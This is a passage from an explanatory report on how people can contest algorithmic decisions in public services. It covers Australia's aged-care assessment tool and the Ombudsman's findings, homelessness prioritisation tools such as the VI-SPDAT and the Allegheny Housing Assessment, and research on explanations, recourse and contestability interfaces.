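The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about Australian federal agencies, began looking into the IAT in April 2026. Its investigation covered the complaints but not the algorithm itself, a scope MND Australia thought too narrow. Australia's human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the investigation and called for human oversight, transparency and review (Australian Human Rights Commission, *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

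In results published on 26 October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main findings were that assessors have no legal authority to replace a result they consider clinically inappropriate, and that public information did not adequately explain how assessors' answers lead to a result. The Weekly Times adds that the department had launched the tool without a meaningful risk assessment.

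The Ombudsman also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the robo-debt scheme. One was to give people affected by automated decisions a clear way to seek review and a plain-language explanation, and to make the business rules and algorithms public. The other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions.

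The Ombudsman said the IAT would be a "technological black box" unless the department became more open about it. A year earlier, the official who described the regression equations had written in an email that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Both descriptions can be true. An expert who had the equations could follow them step by step, unlike the 500 decision trees in Rotterdam's fraud model, but the official acknowledged in the same email that the Rules left them out.

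The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, shortly before the Ombudsman's report. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether outside experts could use it to reproduce results. Reproducing a result would mean entering a client's recorded answers and getting the same level as the department. An advocate able to do this could check for a calculation error and see which answer, if wrong, would have changed the level.

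The investigation did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Its findings are therefore about how the department introduced and ran the system. They don't show that the algorithm usually underestimates people's needs, or support the minister's claim that it is more accurate than what came before.

The department replied by citing the 22,000 trial assessments and the 200,000 later ones. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The government accepted six of the ten recommendations. Rae said the department had accepted the others at least in principle, and that some changes had taken effect after the Ombudsman wrote the report. But the government did not adopt the recommendation for a broad override.

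### Proposals to let people change the result

Politicians had been pressing for an override for months. In February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan asked Rae in parliament whether the reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). Twenty-one federal politicians from different parties signed an open letter calling for the return of human oversight. The government ordered a three-month review of the tool but excluded human oversight from it (Egan, 2026, *Human oversight not part of IAT review*).

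The opposition's spokesperson on aged care, Anne Ruston, then introduced a bill to restore the override. The Greens and Pocock co-sponsored it. The bill would let qualified assessors change a result if they believed the tool had underestimated a person's needs or priority, and would require decision notices to explain how the department had used the tool. The governing Labor party voted against the bill, but the Senate passed it. It must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

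As Aged Care Insite describes it, the bill lets assessors correct underestimates but not overestimates. That protects clients from losing help they have already been told to expect, but it also makes every override cost money. A government with a fixed budget would have to find more funding, lower the standard levels or make people wait longer. This is a real objection to the bill, although it would be weaker if the algorithm turned out to underestimate many people's needs.

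After the Senate vote, Rae promised that the government would devise its own form of human oversight (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*). The result was an escalation route, which Parliament legislated for in October 2026. An assessor will be able to advise that the tool is unsuitable for someone with complex conditions. If a delegate in the department agrees, the person can have what Rae called "an alternate clinically informed approach".

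| | Who could depart from the result | On what ground | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The override bill | Qualified assessors | The tool underestimated the person's needs or priority | Passed the Senate but is not law |
| The Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegates | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | The government has not adopted it |
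| The escalation route | A delegate in the department, on an assessor's advice | The tool cannot properly assess the person's complex condition | Starts on 11 January 2027 |

Rae said that escalation and override were "importantly different", and the difference matters to clients. To escalate a case, an assessor has to show that the tool doesn't suit the person. Someone with motor neurone disease may well qualify. The widow probably would not, because the tool is meant for people who are frail and forgetful. If it gave her too low a level, her assessor would have to argue that her condition was too complex for the tool, when the real objection was that the tool had got an ordinary case wrong.

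The route gives the assessor a way to raise a problem, which the 2025 instructions did not, and a second person checks the assessor's judgement. That check should reduce the differences between assessors that worry the government. How much the route helps will depend on how strictly the department interprets "complex" and how quickly its delegates answer.

In November 2026 the Senate's community affairs committee went further, recommending in an interim report that clinicians be able to override the algorithms and that the government review what clients pay, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). The committee's inquiry into Support at Home, which also covered fees and the effects on hospitals, had begun a year earlier, three days after the scheme started. In July 2026 the Inspector-General of Aged Care had told the committee that design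 flaws prevented the scheme from achieving its purpose.

Yesil (2026), in *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul*, reports that the committee also found that flawed scoring was causing severe delays and pushing people into hospital or residential care too early. A parliamentary inquiry can establish that such cases occur, but showing how many admissions a higher level of home care would have prevented requires a comparison between similar people. Yesil, a doctor, also points out that an override would not repair the algorithm. Assessors might correct the cases they notice while the same fault continued to affect everyone else.

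An independent review of both the classification and the priority algorithms is due to report in the first half of 2027. If it compares the algorithm's levels with clinicians' judgements, it could provide the evidence on accuracy that the Ombudsman's investigation did not. It would also need to measure how much clinicians disagree with one another. Frequent differences of two levels on the same client would strengthen the government's case for standard results. But if clinicians mostly agree and the algorithm usually assigns a lower level than they do, a rule that forbids them to change that level becomes very hard to defend.

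### Computer-generated disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) plans to use a similar approach. Computer-guided tools would generate a disabled person's budget after an assessment of their support needs, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Critics call this "robo-planning". In *Human v Algorithm. NDIS wrecking ball misses target*, Weisenberger (2026) argues that removing people from the process will damage lives.

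The aged-care case suggests that disabled people and their advocates should check whether the new rules treat the generated budget as a starting point, so that a planner who knows the person can argue for a different one. If the rules instead define the correct budget as whatever the tool generates, the planner will be in the same position as the widow's assessor, and evidence about the person's needs will matter only where it changes an answer on the form.

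## What changes when the score decides who is helped first?

An older Australian who wins a review can move from level 3 to level 4 without anyone else dropping a level. But if their priority category rises, other people wait longer. The effect is strongest in homelessness services, where clients compete for a few homes and many never get one.

### Ten clients and three homes

Suppose ten homeless clients, A to J, are on a waiting list in that order, and three homes are free. A, B and C are due to get them. E's caseworker knows that E has stopped going to hospital despite getting sicker, and persuades the agency to move E from fifth place to second. The order is now A, E, B, C, D, so C no longer gets a home.

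C's record is accurate, C's score hasn't changed, and nobody has argued that C needs a home less than before. But nobody spoke for C when the agency made the change, and C may never find out about it. By contrast, when a child-protection team overrides a high score and screens out a family, it doesn't have to investigate another family instead.

To challenge a ranking, a caseworker needs evidence about other clients as well as their own. Suppose a home would remove a client's risk of serious harm over the next year, and C's risk is 50 percent. Giving the home to E would prevent more harm than giving it to C if E's true risk is 58 percent, but less if it is 40 percent. E's caseworker can show that E is in danger, but not that E is in more danger than C, whom the caseworker has never met.

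Corrections also go to the clients who have someone to request them. D's file may have the same gap as E's, but if D has no active caseworker, nobody will point it out. So the order in which clients are helped can be unfair even if the agency grants only well-founded requests.

A person whose score is correct can still get no help. If D's score is right, D's advocate has nothing in it to correct, and the real complaint is that there are only three homes. D might also have lost out because a mistake ranked B too high, but confidentiality would normally prevent D's advocate from checking B's file.

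The shortage in Allegheny County is similar in size. According to the county Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), about 800 places became available in 2019 for more than 2,000 households the county had assessed. Correcting every score would still have left about 1,200 households without a place. The department's *A Bumpy but Worthwhile Ride* (2021) recounts that the county's intake staff, most of whom had trained in social work or a similar field, had to learn to say no.

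### The VI-SPDAT questionnaire

The US and Canadian federal governments require local homelessness services to coordinate how they refer clients to help, instead of each serving whoever comes first. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) explains that communities often do this with a shared database of clients, their past services and the help available. US services must also use an assessment tool to prioritize the most vulnerable clients.

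The most common tool has been the Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT), which scores clients by a fixed rule. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) describes the version used in Los Angeles, which has 35 questions about a client's housing history, risks, daily functioning and health. The answers earn points that add up to a score from 0 to 17. Los Angeles used to rank clients who scored 8 or more for permanent supportive housing, which combines an affordable home with services such as case management.

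A client can dispute this score fairly easily, because it depends on what the client said. A worker can explain a question, ask a follow-up or notice that the client misunderstood. But clients have to tell a near-stranger about drug use, self-harm and risky sex, and those who hold back may score too low. Others exaggerate, and some of the Los Angeles policymakers whom Johnston and colleagues interviewed suspected that clients and case managers inflated answers because they knew a higher score led to housing. An honest client with an honest caseworker could then lose a home to someone whose caseworker knows how the score is used.

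The evidence for the questionnaire is poor. *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing* (Cheng, Drayton and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found the questionnaire poorly validated and racially biased. A 2018 analysis by Allegheny County found that the questionnaire's scores did not significantly predict whether people would return to homeless services.

Cheng and colleagues also examined the county's own records for single adults. Before the county replaced the questionnaire, Black clients averaged 7.5 points and white clients 8.4. Housing programmes enrolled 14.5 percent of Black clients and 17.6 percent of white clients, but enrolled Black and white clients with the same score at similar rates. The enrolment gap therefore seems to have come at least partly from the scores, and treating people with the same score alike did not remove it. A difference in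 average scores doesn't prove bias, since one group could be in more danger. But when the researchers applied the county's later model to the same period, it gave Black clients slightly higher scores than white clients.

By December 2020 the questionnaire's maintainers had announced they would phase it out, and its creators have repeatedly said they never meant it for matching people to housing. Communities across the country have looked for alternatives. Los Angeles now uses the score to decide who is eligible, not to rank them, and has worked on a revised version. Allegheny County's *Prioritizing Admission to Mental Health Housing Services* (2023) also criticizes the old process for putting people on waiting lists even when they were unlikely ever to get a place. A better score can't solve that problem unless the agency also tells people their chances of getting one.

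### The Allegheny Housing Assessment

In August 2020 Allegheny County replaced the questionnaire with a trained model, the Allegheny Housing Assessment. A worker presses a button, and the program collects the client's records from the county's data warehouse, including jail stays, medical treatment, past homelessness and contact with child welfare. It gives the client a score from 1 to 10, and a vacancy normally goes to the eligible person or family with the highest score.

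The original version predicted three harms over the next 12 months: a stay in a mental health hospital, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits. An update in August 2025 added a fourth, homelessness, measured as using a shelter or having contact with a street outreach team. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Housing Assessment* (2026) explains the calculation. Separate models score the client from 1 to 20 for each harm, and the program converts these scores into points. The highest score for homelessness earns 15 points and the highest score for each of the other three harms earns 5, so homelessness counts for half of the possible total. The program adds the points and converts the total into the final score.

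The county's own housing decisions affected the records it used to update the model. If housing prevents harm, the clients the old model ranked highest would look safe in later records because they got homes. The county therefore trained the new model only on clients who had not received housing, and gave extra weight to those who most resembled the clients who had.

The new version predicts homelessness much better than the old one. When one client who was later homeless and one who wasn't are picked at random, the old model gives the first a higher score about 54 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. The new model does so 68 percent of the time. Among clients with a score of 10, 58 percent were homeless again within a year, compared with 32 percent of all clients.

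Changing the target also changed who got priority. Among single adults with a score of 10, who are the most likely to get housing, the share of women fell from 30 to 23 percent. Among the highest-scoring families, the share headed by women fell from 83 to 71 percent. The county attributes the change to men's greater risk of remaining homeless and concludes that the update does not substantially shift resources. That conclusion is hard to accept, because the share of women among the top-scoring single adults fell by almost a quarter. A woman whose score dropped from 10 to 9 could not have regained her place even with a perfect record and an excellent caseworker.

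### How Allegheny's workers can add information

Clients can't opt out of the model if the county has enough data about them. If it doesn't, a worker uses the *alternative assessment*, a shorter questionnaire with questions on topics such as health, income and recent hospital visits. Workers have to use it for people whose records go back less than 90 days, recent arrivals, those who haven't lived in the county consistently, and people fleeing domestic violence who may have been unable to use services.

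The county then uses whichever score is higher, so the second assessment can only help the client who takes it. But it can push other clients down the list, and they don't get a second assessment in response.

Cheng and colleagues found that the alternative assessment mattered for racial equality. In about the first 18 months after the model's launch, workers used it for 24.5 percent of white clients and 11.8 percent of Black clients, largely because the county had less complete records on white clients. Programmes enrolled Black and white clients at similar rates when the model's score decided their priority, but among clients who took the alternative assessment, they enrolled 30 percent of white clients and 15 percent of Black clients.

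This doesn't show that workers favoured white clients. Only 399 people took the alternative assessment, and white clients were more likely to meet other criteria for housing, such as long-term homelessness. After the researchers adjusted for such differences, the racial gap was no longer statistically significant, mainly because the estimate became less precise. (One of the researchers had led the tool's development.) Still, overall enrolment remained unequal after the county adopted a model whose scores were similar for both groups, which a check on the scores alone would have missed.

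The alternative assessment predicts future homelessness correctly in only 55 percent of the random pairs. The update made this weakness more important because homelessness now makes up half of the main score.

Workers can help in two other ways. If the score doesn't fit what a client has told them, they can discuss the case with colleagues, which the county says they can always do. They can also stay in touch with the client. The county removes clients from the waiting list if it can't reach them every 45 days, unless they are in a shelter or an outreach programme. An outside counsellor who knows where a client sleeps can therefore protect that client's place on the list, even if the counsellor knows nothing about the score.

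### What workers and homeless people said about the tool

Workers have found these options harder to use than the official description suggests. Kuo, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI*, interviewed four county outreach workers, five staff of non-profit services and twelve people who were or had been homeless. They gave the tool a pseudonym and didn't name the county, but their description matches Allegheny's original model. They used comic strips to explain each stage of the tool's design, from the choice of target to the use of the score. They asked participants what they would do, then told them what the county had done.

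One worker described a man with schizophrenia who had lived in abandoned houses for two years and scored 3. The worker could file a request to give him priority, but such requests were rare and took a lot of effort. Workers who disagreed with a score could also run the alternative assessment, but "we're really not supposed to do that", the same worker said. A worker with a heavy caseload may request priority for one client but not for another with an equally strong case.

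Participants gave good reasons why someone in danger might have a low score. The model treats hospital visits as a sign of risk, but one worker said that a person who stops going to the emergency room and moves into a tent may be in worse health than before. A formerly homeless man had left a hospital in pain after staff searched him three times. Visits to free clinics don't always appear in county records, and young people and the newly homeless may have little history. A service provider feared that clients would have to go through the worst of street life before they qualified.

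Some of these objections concern facts missing about one client, and a worker could use them to request priority for that client. Others concern what the model is meant to predict. One provider thought it measured costs to public institutions more than harm to people, since hospital stays and jail bookings are expensive. Some participants rejected ranking altogether because they thought everyone had a right to housing. A county worker doubted that homeless people could give useful feedback on the tool, but these comments are specific enough to test. For example, the county could check whether clients whose hospital visits suddenly stop are at higher risk than their scores suggest.

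The study can't show how often the model is wrong, because it has few participants and relies on cases they chose to describe. But it does show that some of them had known little about the tool. One woman had phoned the county to update her information but couldn't reach anyone. After learning how the tool worked, she planned to send new documents about her medical problems. A county worker said they would now be more open with clients about their scores.

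A higher priority may not lead to the right home. County workers said that some people with a score of 10 had ended up in programmes with too little support because places there were easier to find. They said these people had traumatic experiences there. An advocate needs to ask what kind of place is available as well as how soon.

### Should clients know their place in the queue?

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 policymakers who influence how Los Angeles matches people to housing. The researchers presented a proposed AI system that would assign each client to a queue for one type of help and could show clients their place in it. By the system's own estimates, it would help about 300 more people leave homelessness. Nearly all the policymakers were open to using AI for matching if people stayed involved in the decisions.

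They disagreed about whether clients should be told their place in line. One said that a homeless person would want to know when they might get a home, but worried that the system was too complicated to give a reliable answer. Another feared that people would stop engaging with the government if they learned they might wait ten years. These concerns are real, but if places are kept secret, someone like C cannot object to losing one. Clients in Allegheny had asked to understand their position better, and in January 2026 the county was still considering how to tell them.

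The interviews also show that some people can change the order without giving evidence about the client. One policymaker said that when a politician phones to demand a home for a particular client, "we have to do it", whatever the client's score. Others thought clients were lucky if they got a better caseworker. Thirteen interviews are too few to establish how common such interventions are, but an agency that wants to know who benefits from exceptions would have to record informal ones too.

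### How scarcity affects different groups

Even without exceptions, ranking can leave one group with much worse chances than another. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, compare two ways of sharing B homes among categories of people. *Hierarchical prioritization* serves the top category first, then the next, until the homes run out. Everyone in the category where they run out has the same chance:

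P = (B − number of people in higher categories) / number of people in this category

Everyone above that category gets a home and everyone below it gets nothing. *Weighted prioritization* reserves a share of the homes for each category. If category i contains nᵢ people and has weight wᵢ, each person's chance is:

Pᵢ = min(1, wᵢB / (nᵢ × sum of all weights))

They then compare how two groups fare, using both the difference between their chances and the ratio. Suppose each group has 100 people. The top category contains 40 people from group 1 and 10 from group 2, and everyone else is in the lower category. Hierarchical prioritization gives these results:

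| Homes | Group 1 housed | Group 2 housed | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8% | 2% | 6 points | 4 to 1 |
| 50 | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 4 to 1 |
| 125 | 70% | 55% | 15 points | 1.3 to 1 |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | none | 1 to 1 |

With only 10 homes, an official might find a difference of 6 percentage points acceptable, but people in group 2 could see that members of group 1 are four times as likely to get a home. If the agency reserved half of the homes for each category, the chances would be 6 percent and 4 percent, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. But only five people from the top category would get a home, instead of ten.

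Moon and Guha conclude that hierarchical prioritization can produce "explosive" relative disparities when resources are very scarce. That is true if one group is almost absent from the top category. Otherwise, as the table shows, the ratio between the groups' chances of getting a home stays the same until everyone in that category has one, however few homes there are. In their own example, which uses shelter data from a large North American city, the disparity is modest. If families come before single adults and 5 percent of people get housing, refugee claimants are 26 percent more likely to get it than others, because a larger share of them are in families. Reserving 70 percent of places for families and 30 percent for single adults reduces this to 13 percent.

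The model is deliberately simple. It covers a single round of allocation and doesn't measure whether those in the top category need help more than others. If they do, some inequality between groups may be justified. Moon and Guha say they want to clarify the trade-offs of ranking, not to argue against it.

The model also shows who loses when an agency makes an exception. If the agency moves someone from the bottom category to the top, everyone in the category where the homes run out has a smaller chance of getting one. With 100 people in that category, each person's chance falls by one percentage point. When every client has a separate rank, one person loses the home they would have received, as C did. Reserving homes for particular groups limits who can lose. Allegheny sets aside some places for families and others for individuals, so moving a family up the list can't take a place reserved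 for a single adult.

### Exceptions as a limited supply

If every exception costs someone else a home, an agency may want to limit how many a worker can make. Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026), in *Budgeting Discretion*, model a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T decisions. In each decision, two households need one place. The default rule gives it to the household that is worse off, but the other household might benefit more. The gain from an override is:

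Δ = max(I₂ − I₁, 0)

Here I₁ is how much the place would improve life for the worse-off household, and I₂ is how much it would improve life for the other. The formula subtracts what the displaced household loses, which E's caseworker could not do. But it assumes that the agency should maximise the total benefit. In this model, a caseworker who overrides the score deliberately passes over the household that really is more vulnerable, and many people would object to that.

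The caseworker should use an override only if the gain today is at least as large as the value of keeping the override for later. If V(t, k) is the expected total welfare with t decisions left and k overrides available, the rule is to override when:

Δ ≥ V(t − 1, k) − V(t − 1, k − 1)

For example, suppose a worker has one override and two decisions left. Half of all decisions offer no gain from an override, a quarter offer a gain of 4, and a quarter offer a gain of 16. Saving the override for the last decision would gain 5 on average, so the worker should use it on the first decision if the gain is 16 but not if it is 4.

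Suppose the possible gains are 8 and 12 instead of 4 and 16. The average is still 5, but both gains exceed it, so the worker should use the override today if there is any gain. Multiplying every gain by 100 would not change this decision, because the value of waiting would rise by the same factor.

The paper's main result is that the chance an ideal worker uses an override at any point depends only on the shape of the distribution of improvements from a place. Adding the same amount to every improvement, or multiplying every improvement by the same positive number, doesn't change that chance. The worker should save overrides if a few cases offer enormous improvements, but use them early and routinely if most improvements are similar.

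The model takes the number of overrides a worker has as given, but an agency can use it to calculate how much one more would add. In the example with gains of 4 and 16, the first override adds 7.75 to the expected total over two decisions, and a second adds only 2.25. The agency could keep adding overrides until the gain from the next one no longer justified the work of reviewing it.

In the model, allowing more exceptions never does harm, because the worker always judges the gains correctly. Real workers don't always do so, and the bail judges' overrides were mostly no better than random. The best reason for a limit is therefore that it might make workers choose their strongest cases, an effect the model doesn't include. But a fixed limit would be a poor way to handle factual errors, because a client with a stranger's jail record in their file deserves a correction even if the worker has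 used up the month's exceptions.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in either emergency shelter or transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no scoring tool, so the researchers inferred their usual rule with a small decision tree and counted departures from it as overrides.

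When about four more people had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers had 19 percent lower odds of denying it to a household that would usually get it. The odds of any override were also 24 percent higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Both patterns fit the model, but neither proves that workers were saving overrides. Staff may have left harder cases until after the weekend, for instance, and some apparent overrides may reflect mistakes in the inferred rule.

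Whatever the explanation, timing matters to an advocate because the same request may succeed in a week when several places are free and fail when none are. Workers also need to know whether overrides are limited. Allegheny's child-protection screeners didn't know how many were acceptable. A worker in that position can't tell whether to use an override for today's client or save it for someone who may need it more.

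## Which explanations and tools help workers challenge a result?

A worker with one override left, or none, needs to find the strongest grounds for challenging a result. A good explanation can point the worker to a record to check or a fact to dispute. But even an accurate explanation can lead the worker to make the wrong request, such as asking a client to behave differently when the agency should correct its file.

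### Four kinds of explanation

Suppose a benefits agency uses a fixed rule to flag claims for a fraud check:

score = 2m + 3a + h

Here m is the number of missed appointments, a is the number of address changes and h is the household size. The agency flags every claim that scores 10 or more. A woman who lives alone has missed two appointments, and her file lists two address changes. Her score is 4 + 6 + 1 = 11, so the agency flags her claim. A counsellor helping her might receive any of four kinds of explanation.

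The first is a list of *which inputs counted most*. Address changes contributed 6 points, missed appointments 4 and household size 1. These contributions are easy to work out for a rule that adds up points, but programmers have to approximate them for a model like Rotterdam's. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the client's record, runs the model on each copy and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights describe only how the model treats people with records like hers.

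*Similar past cases* show what happened to earlier clients whose records most resemble hers. If investigators cleared nine of the ten most similar claimants, the counsellor can argue that the flag is weak evidence. But a program can compare only recorded facts, so it might match a woman who moved to escape a violent partner with a man who moved for seasonal work.

A *counterfactual explanation* might tell the counsellor that with one missed appointment fewer, the woman would have scored 9 and avoided the flag.

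An *account of the procedure* includes how the agency selected the claim, who can change the decision and how long the client has to object. With one, Oran, the Rotterdam claimant, would have known from the start that the city had picked him in a check on single men rather than through its model.

An agency can provide all of these without defending the rule itself. In *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue that people affected by a decision also need justifications. The agency could describe the rule by telling the woman that each address change adds three points, but to justify it, the agency would have to give a reason for treating a house move as a sign of fraud. If the agency has no good reason, the counsellor can object to the system as a whole, even if every entry in the woman's file is correct.

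### The cheapest change and the correct record

Recourse can be stated as a search problem. If x is the client's current record and f(x) is the model's result, the task is to find a new record x′ that solves:

minimise c(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being favourable and x′ being in A(x)

The function c measures how much money, time or effort it takes to get from x to x′. The set A(x) contains only the changes that are feasible for this client. It excludes becoming three years younger, for example.

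The woman's record is x = (2, 2, 1), and a favourable result is any score below 10. Two small changes would be enough:

| Change | New record | New score |
|---|---|---|
| One missed appointment fewer | (1, 2, 1) | 9 |
| One address change fewer | (2, 1, 1) | 8 |

If attending an appointment takes a client 1 unit of effort and staying in a home she cannot afford takes 10, the easiest change is to miss one fewer appointment. Another client might find it harder to attend, perhaps because she looks after a disabled parent. A program that assumes each change takes everyone the same effort will therefore give some people poor advice.

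The advice also helps only with future scores. If the rule counts missed appointments over the past year, she has to keep attending until an old one drops out of the total.

Another difficulty is that a counterfactual specifies what would have to be different but not how to bring it about. Karimi and colleagues, as described by Huang and Grote, point out that inputs often affect each other. If the woman missed an appointment because the letter went to her old address, one fewer move would also have meant one fewer missed appointment. Her record would then be (1, 1, 1) and her score 6. Karimi and colleagues therefore propose searching for the least demanding action and including its knock-on effects in the calculation. This requires someone to first supply a model of what causes what.

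Now suppose the counsellor compares the file with the woman's tenancy agreement and finds that a clerk entered the same move twice. The correct record is (2, 1, 1), which scores 8. The recourse advice and the correction both bring the score below 10, but only the correction shows that the agency was wrong. If the woman follows the recourse advice, the original flag stands and she has to change her behaviour because of it. Getting the record corrected lets her ask the agency to withdraw the flag and reverse its effects, such as a suspended payment.

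The corrected record matches the second row of the table. A program that gave only the easiest change would have recommended attending appointments and left out the address change, which could have led the counsellor to the duplicate.

Some errors don't change the decision. If the woman had missed three appointments, removing the duplicate would lower her score from 13 to 10, and the agency would still flag her. The counsellor therefore needs to recalculate the score before using the error to challenge the result. For trained models, Freiesleben and colleagues propose *what-if access*, which would let people run the model on a limited set of alternative inputs.

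This would give a client a strong argument. If she can prove the true facts, and the agency's own model gives a different decision for those facts, the agency can defend its original decision only by questioning the model it relies on. She doesn't have to understand how the model works or show that it is biased.

### What counterfactuals can support

In their August 2026 paper, Huang and Grote ask when a counterfactual gives someone sufficient grounds to demand that a decision be revoked. Their standard is fairly low. The evidence must show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review, but it need not justify overturning the decision. They consider three kinds of complaint.

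Counterfactuals are most useful for showing discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, that alone may be grounds to demand a review. Discrimination usually concerns traits people can't change, such as race, gender or age. Recourse tools look for changes people can make, so they may leave out the counterfactuals that matter most for contesting a decision. The same counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes.

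There are also many counterfactuals to check. Being white or being a man might not have changed the result on its own, but being a white man might have. Two such traits give three combinations to test, and ten give 1,023, even if each trait has only two values. An agency that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose could pick harmless ones, a practice that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking".

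The second kind of complaint is that a generally reliable model is wrong about this person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a man because he is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. The counterfactual shows that his diet changed the prediction, but he needs medical knowledge to see why it shouldn't have. Similarly, our flagged claimant might learn that missed appointments raised her score and reply that she was in hospital on both days.

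Counterfactuals are least useful for finding ordinary mistakes in a record. In another of the paper's examples, a bank rejects a mortgage applicant because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. She might discover the mistake if the bank happened to tell her what ratio would have qualified, since she could see that hers was already lower. But it would be much easier for the bank to show her the ratio it used and ask whether it was correct. The counsellor with the tenancy agreement would also have found a copy of the file more useful than a list of counterfactuals.

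Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical. An explanation can conflict with common sense, as when a screener in Allegheny learns that having more children lowers a family's score. Even if the screener's intuition is right, they argue, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among people with similar records, and it may still be right about this family. They prove versions of this claim for counterfactuals, LIME and *anchors*, which list facts that are nearly always enough to produce a result. Most models make errors somewhere, so such a conflict doesn't justify reversing a particular decision.

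Huang and Grote want enough evidence to start a review, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues want enough to win it, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. A counsellor could reasonably use a suspicious counterfactual to prompt a review, and then a corrected record or a hospital letter to change the decision.

### How much would another model disagree?

Freiesleben and colleagues also show how an agency could put a number on its doubt about a result. Suppose it trains 100 models on the same data, varying only choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as a random starting value. All the models predict about equally well, but 70 would flag a client and 30 would not. If the true probabilities justify a flag, 30 models are wrong about her. If they don't, 70 are wrong. A model chosen at random from the 100 therefore has at least a 30 percent chance of being wrong about her:

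minimum chance of error = min(share of models that flag her, share that do not)

The calculation assumes that the facts on file are correct and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Disagreement between models can be high because they all score the client close to the threshold, or because their estimates of her risk differ widely.

A counsellor can't train 100 models, so Freiesleben and colleagues want agencies to report this disagreement with each decision. Disagreement of 30 percent would be a good reason to review the decision, although it doesn't establish that the flag was wrong. Disagreement near zero wouldn't make the decision safe, because all 100 models would have learned from the same records and would share any fault in them.

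### The caseworker as a guide to the model

Huang and Grote propose making counterfactuals more useful by letting people choose which ones to test on a model. A client could enter a different address history, then a different gender, and see whether the result changed. The agency could then no longer disclose only the counterfactuals that suited it.

The number of questions would have to be limited, because unlimited questions might let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information about other people. Clients would then have to choose which questions to ask. They could start with the most likely errors or cover a wider range of subjects.

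Many clients wouldn't know where to start in challenging a result. Huang and Grote compare them with a patient who has an unexplained headache. The patient knows more than anyone about their own life but may not realise which detail matters, so a good physician asks the right questions. A caseworker with legal, statistical and practical knowledge could similarly learn about the client's circumstances and suggest what to test. For example, a caseworker who had seen many disputed flags might ask early on whether the client had been in hospital.

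This gives frontline workers an important role, but the paper doesn't settle who should employ them. It describes the relationship between the client and the decision-maker as adversarial. An agency caseworker may know the model well but hesitate to build a case against their employer. An outside counsellor is freer to do so but may know much less about the model.

Huang and Grote acknowledge other drawbacks. People who understand a model can manipulate their inputs, and those who are already better off may be best able to do so. Agencies or their suppliers may want to protect business secrets. Some critics also object to demanding more openness from algorithms than from human officials. The proposal is a philosophical argument, and for simplicity it assumes that the model alone makes the decision. Where an official makes the final decision, the client would also need to know how that official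 used the result.

### An interface designed with social counsellors

In the study closest to this proposal, *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop*, Schmude, Pahr and colleagues (2026) developed an interface to help social counsellors understand and contest the results of a welfare-fraud detection system. They used participatory design, in which future users help shape a tool. They first analysed what counsellors needed to know, then turned those needs into requirements for the interface's functions and ease of use. Finally, they designed and evaluated interfaces that met the requirements, starting with simple versions and moving to more finished ones.

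Counsellors gave priority to information about the procedure and to tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively. Such tools fit Huang and Grote's idea of letting people ask a model their own questions. Research that concentrates on explaining calculations misses part of what counsellors need, because they also have to know where to send the evidence.

The counsellors also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how clients might feel. Sensitivity matters because counsellors may have to share an explanation with the client it describes. In Rotterdam, for example, a history of depression had raised Oran's score. A counsellor might need that fact to challenge the score but would want to choose when and how to discuss it with him.

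Schmude and colleagues found that explanations could help by bringing out possible reasons for contesting a decision and by making it easier to talk to clients. They also found that contesting a decision involves counsellors, clients and agencies, and that human intervention remains crucial. Their findings are good evidence of what a counsellor would want from such a tool. Researchers would have to compare dispute outcomes with and without the tool to show that it gets more wrong flags removed.

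Earlier interviews described in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) support the same conclusion about procedure and context. In one study, 24 people without technical training had half an hour to ask about an algorithm before deciding whether they would adopt it. Half of them considered a system for predicting Austrian job-seekers' chances of employment, and the other half considered a health wristband. Participants wanted to know why an institution would use the system and how it would affect people's relationships, questions that existing methods of explanation didn't address. Those who saw high risks asked mostly about intentions and consequences, while those who saw low risks asked more about how the system worked.

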